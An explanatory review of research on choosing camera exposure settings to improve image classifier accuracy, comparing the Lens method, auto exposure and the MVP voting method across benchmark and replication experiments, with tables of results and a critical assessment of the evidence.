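Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES Diverse, the set of printed pictures, to test Lens on objects that reflect light instead of emitting it like a screen. They printed the 1,000 test pictures of ImageNet-ES on separate A4 plastic sheets and fixed each sheet 28 cm from a Canon camera in a dark room. They photographed each sheet under six kinds of lighting, which differed in strength and direction. Under each, the camera took five auto-exposure shots and 27 shots with manual settings, combining three values each of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. They took 192,000 photos in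 total and cropped each one to the printed picture.

The table gives average accuracy over 12 models. The last two rows require labels.

| How the exposure was chosen | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (ImageNet-ES Diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| One fixed setting, best in hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Best setting for each picture in hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

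Lens gave higher accuracy than auto exposure for every model on both sets. It also did better than adapting the classifier to auto-exposure photos. For ResNet-18 on the prints, accuracy with auto exposure was 13.1% without adaptation and at most 20.0% with new normalisation statistics or TENT, compared with 34.6% with Lens.

Lens's lead over a fixed setting is less certain. The fixed setting in the table had to serve all 12 models and both sets of photos. In the original screen experiment, the best setting for each of five models gave 80.1% to 94.7%, a little more than Lens achieved with the same models, but those settings had an advantage because they were chosen on the test photos. Still, where the lighting stays constant, as on an inspection line, choosing a setting once by testing it on labelled items may work as well as Lens and needs only one photo per item.

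Taking all 27 photos took 2.41 seconds, which is too slow for moving objects. The 18 fastest settings took 0.16 seconds. With EfficientNet-B0, using only these settings did not lower accuracy on the screen, but it lowered accuracy on the prints from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because prints reflect little light and often need longer exposures.

### Combining several exposures

Im and colleagues extended sensor control to models that match pictures with text. They found that when Lens picked a photo that led to a wrong answer, the photo's features were often far from those of ordinary pictures, even though the model was confident. Their method, MVP, therefore chooses photos by their features:

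1. Photograph the scene with the 27 settings.
2. For each photo, compute the mean and variance of the features in the model's first three layers. Keep the five photos that come closest to stored values from ImageNet.
3. Make 63 cropped or flipped copies of each, which gives 320 pictures with the originals.
4. Keep the 3% with the most certain predictions and let them vote on the class.

On ImageNet-ES Diverse, MVP reached 67.3%, compared with 61.1% for CLIP with Lens and 37.7% for CLIP with auto exposure. MVP's lead over Lens comes partly from its use of a better-tuned version of CLIP. With the standard version, MVP scored 64.3%, about three points more than Lens.

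Most of MVP's advantage comes from the voting. Accuracy was already 66.4% when all 27 exposures went through steps 3 and 4, with no selection by features. Choosing five photos by confidence, as Lens would, and then voting gave 66.8%. Voting helps because a confident error on one photo no longer determines the answer. The choice of layers in step 2 also matters a great deal. Using the last three instead of the first three reduced accuracy to 18.9%, possibly because later layers respond more to the object than to the exposure.

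### Repeating the camera experiment

In November 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested whether Lens would keep its advantage when the photos were taken differently. They chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures at random, printed them again and photographed them with a Sony camera under five strengths of light. The four new setups combined two print sizes with two zoom levels. They used the same 27 manual settings and 12 model configurations, and also evaluated the original photos of the 20 pictures.

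| Photos | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting in hindsight | Best setting for each picture in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print, 28 mm | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, 70 mm | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, 28 mm | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |
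| Four real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 97.9% |

On the released photos, Lens led by 21 points, so the original finding holds there. In the four new setups, auto exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Each of the 20 pictures counts for 5 points, so these results are effectively ties. They also vary between models. EfficientNet-B0 did better with Lens in all four setups, while the larger DINOv2 model did better with auto exposure.

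The first new setup was meant to resemble the original one, and Lens scored about the same in both, 52.3% and 49.0%. But auto exposure scored 53.9% in the new setup, compared with 28.4% in the original. The disagreement is therefore mainly about why auto exposure did so badly in the released photos, not how well Lens works.

Yuan and colleagues suggest four possible causes but could not confirm any of them:

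- **Print and photo quality:** The released photos look blurrier and show less texture. The size of the picture in the frame is an unlikely cause, because the cropped pictures were only slightly larger in the first new setup, typically about 310 pixels wide instead of 280.
- **Light metering:** The camera may have set the exposure for the white sheet around the print, which would leave the print itself too dark. The small prints in the new setups also had a white surround, so this explanation would require the two cameras to measure light differently.
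- **Lighting:** The lamps differed, although the original lighting does not seem to have been much harder.
- **Camera and lens:** Canon and Sony may use different rules for auto exposure and image processing.

Checking these explanations would require the original uncropped photos and their camera data, or new experiments that change one factor at a time.

The last row of the table comes from scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, which avoid the problems of photographing prints. Yuan and colleagues photographed them in dim reflected light, front light and backlight, with 288 manual settings. Any dog breed counted as correct for the dog, and they treated cars and frogs similarly. Each classifier configuration had only 12 scenes to classify, so the 11-point lead of auto exposure amounts to between one and two scenes. Choosing from 288 photos may also have lowered Lens's accuracy, since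 each extra photo is another chance of a confident mistake.

Choosing the best exposure for each scene in hindsight gave 79% to 98% accuracy in the new tests, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that sensor control still has potential. These figures overstate that potential, because they count a scene as correct if the classifier gets any of its photos right. A classifier that was right 20% of the time, independently for each photo, would get at least one of 27 photos right in 99.8% of scenes. Photos of the same scene are not independent, but luck still raises the score. On the original screen photos, hindsight selection reached 95.4% accuracy, higher than the 90.7% on the undamaged pictures.

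Baek and colleagues have strong evidence, from many pictures and models, that Lens can restore a classifier's accuracy when auto exposure fails. The evidence comes from one camera and one room, and the comparison between MVP and auto exposure relies on the same photos. Yuan and colleagues show that a large advantage on one benchmark may disappear in another setup, but they don't have enough evidence to show that auto exposure is generally better. The first thing for an operator to check is whether auto exposure is failing at all. They can find out by using auto exposure and several fixed settings to photograph the labelled items kept for testing equipment changes.
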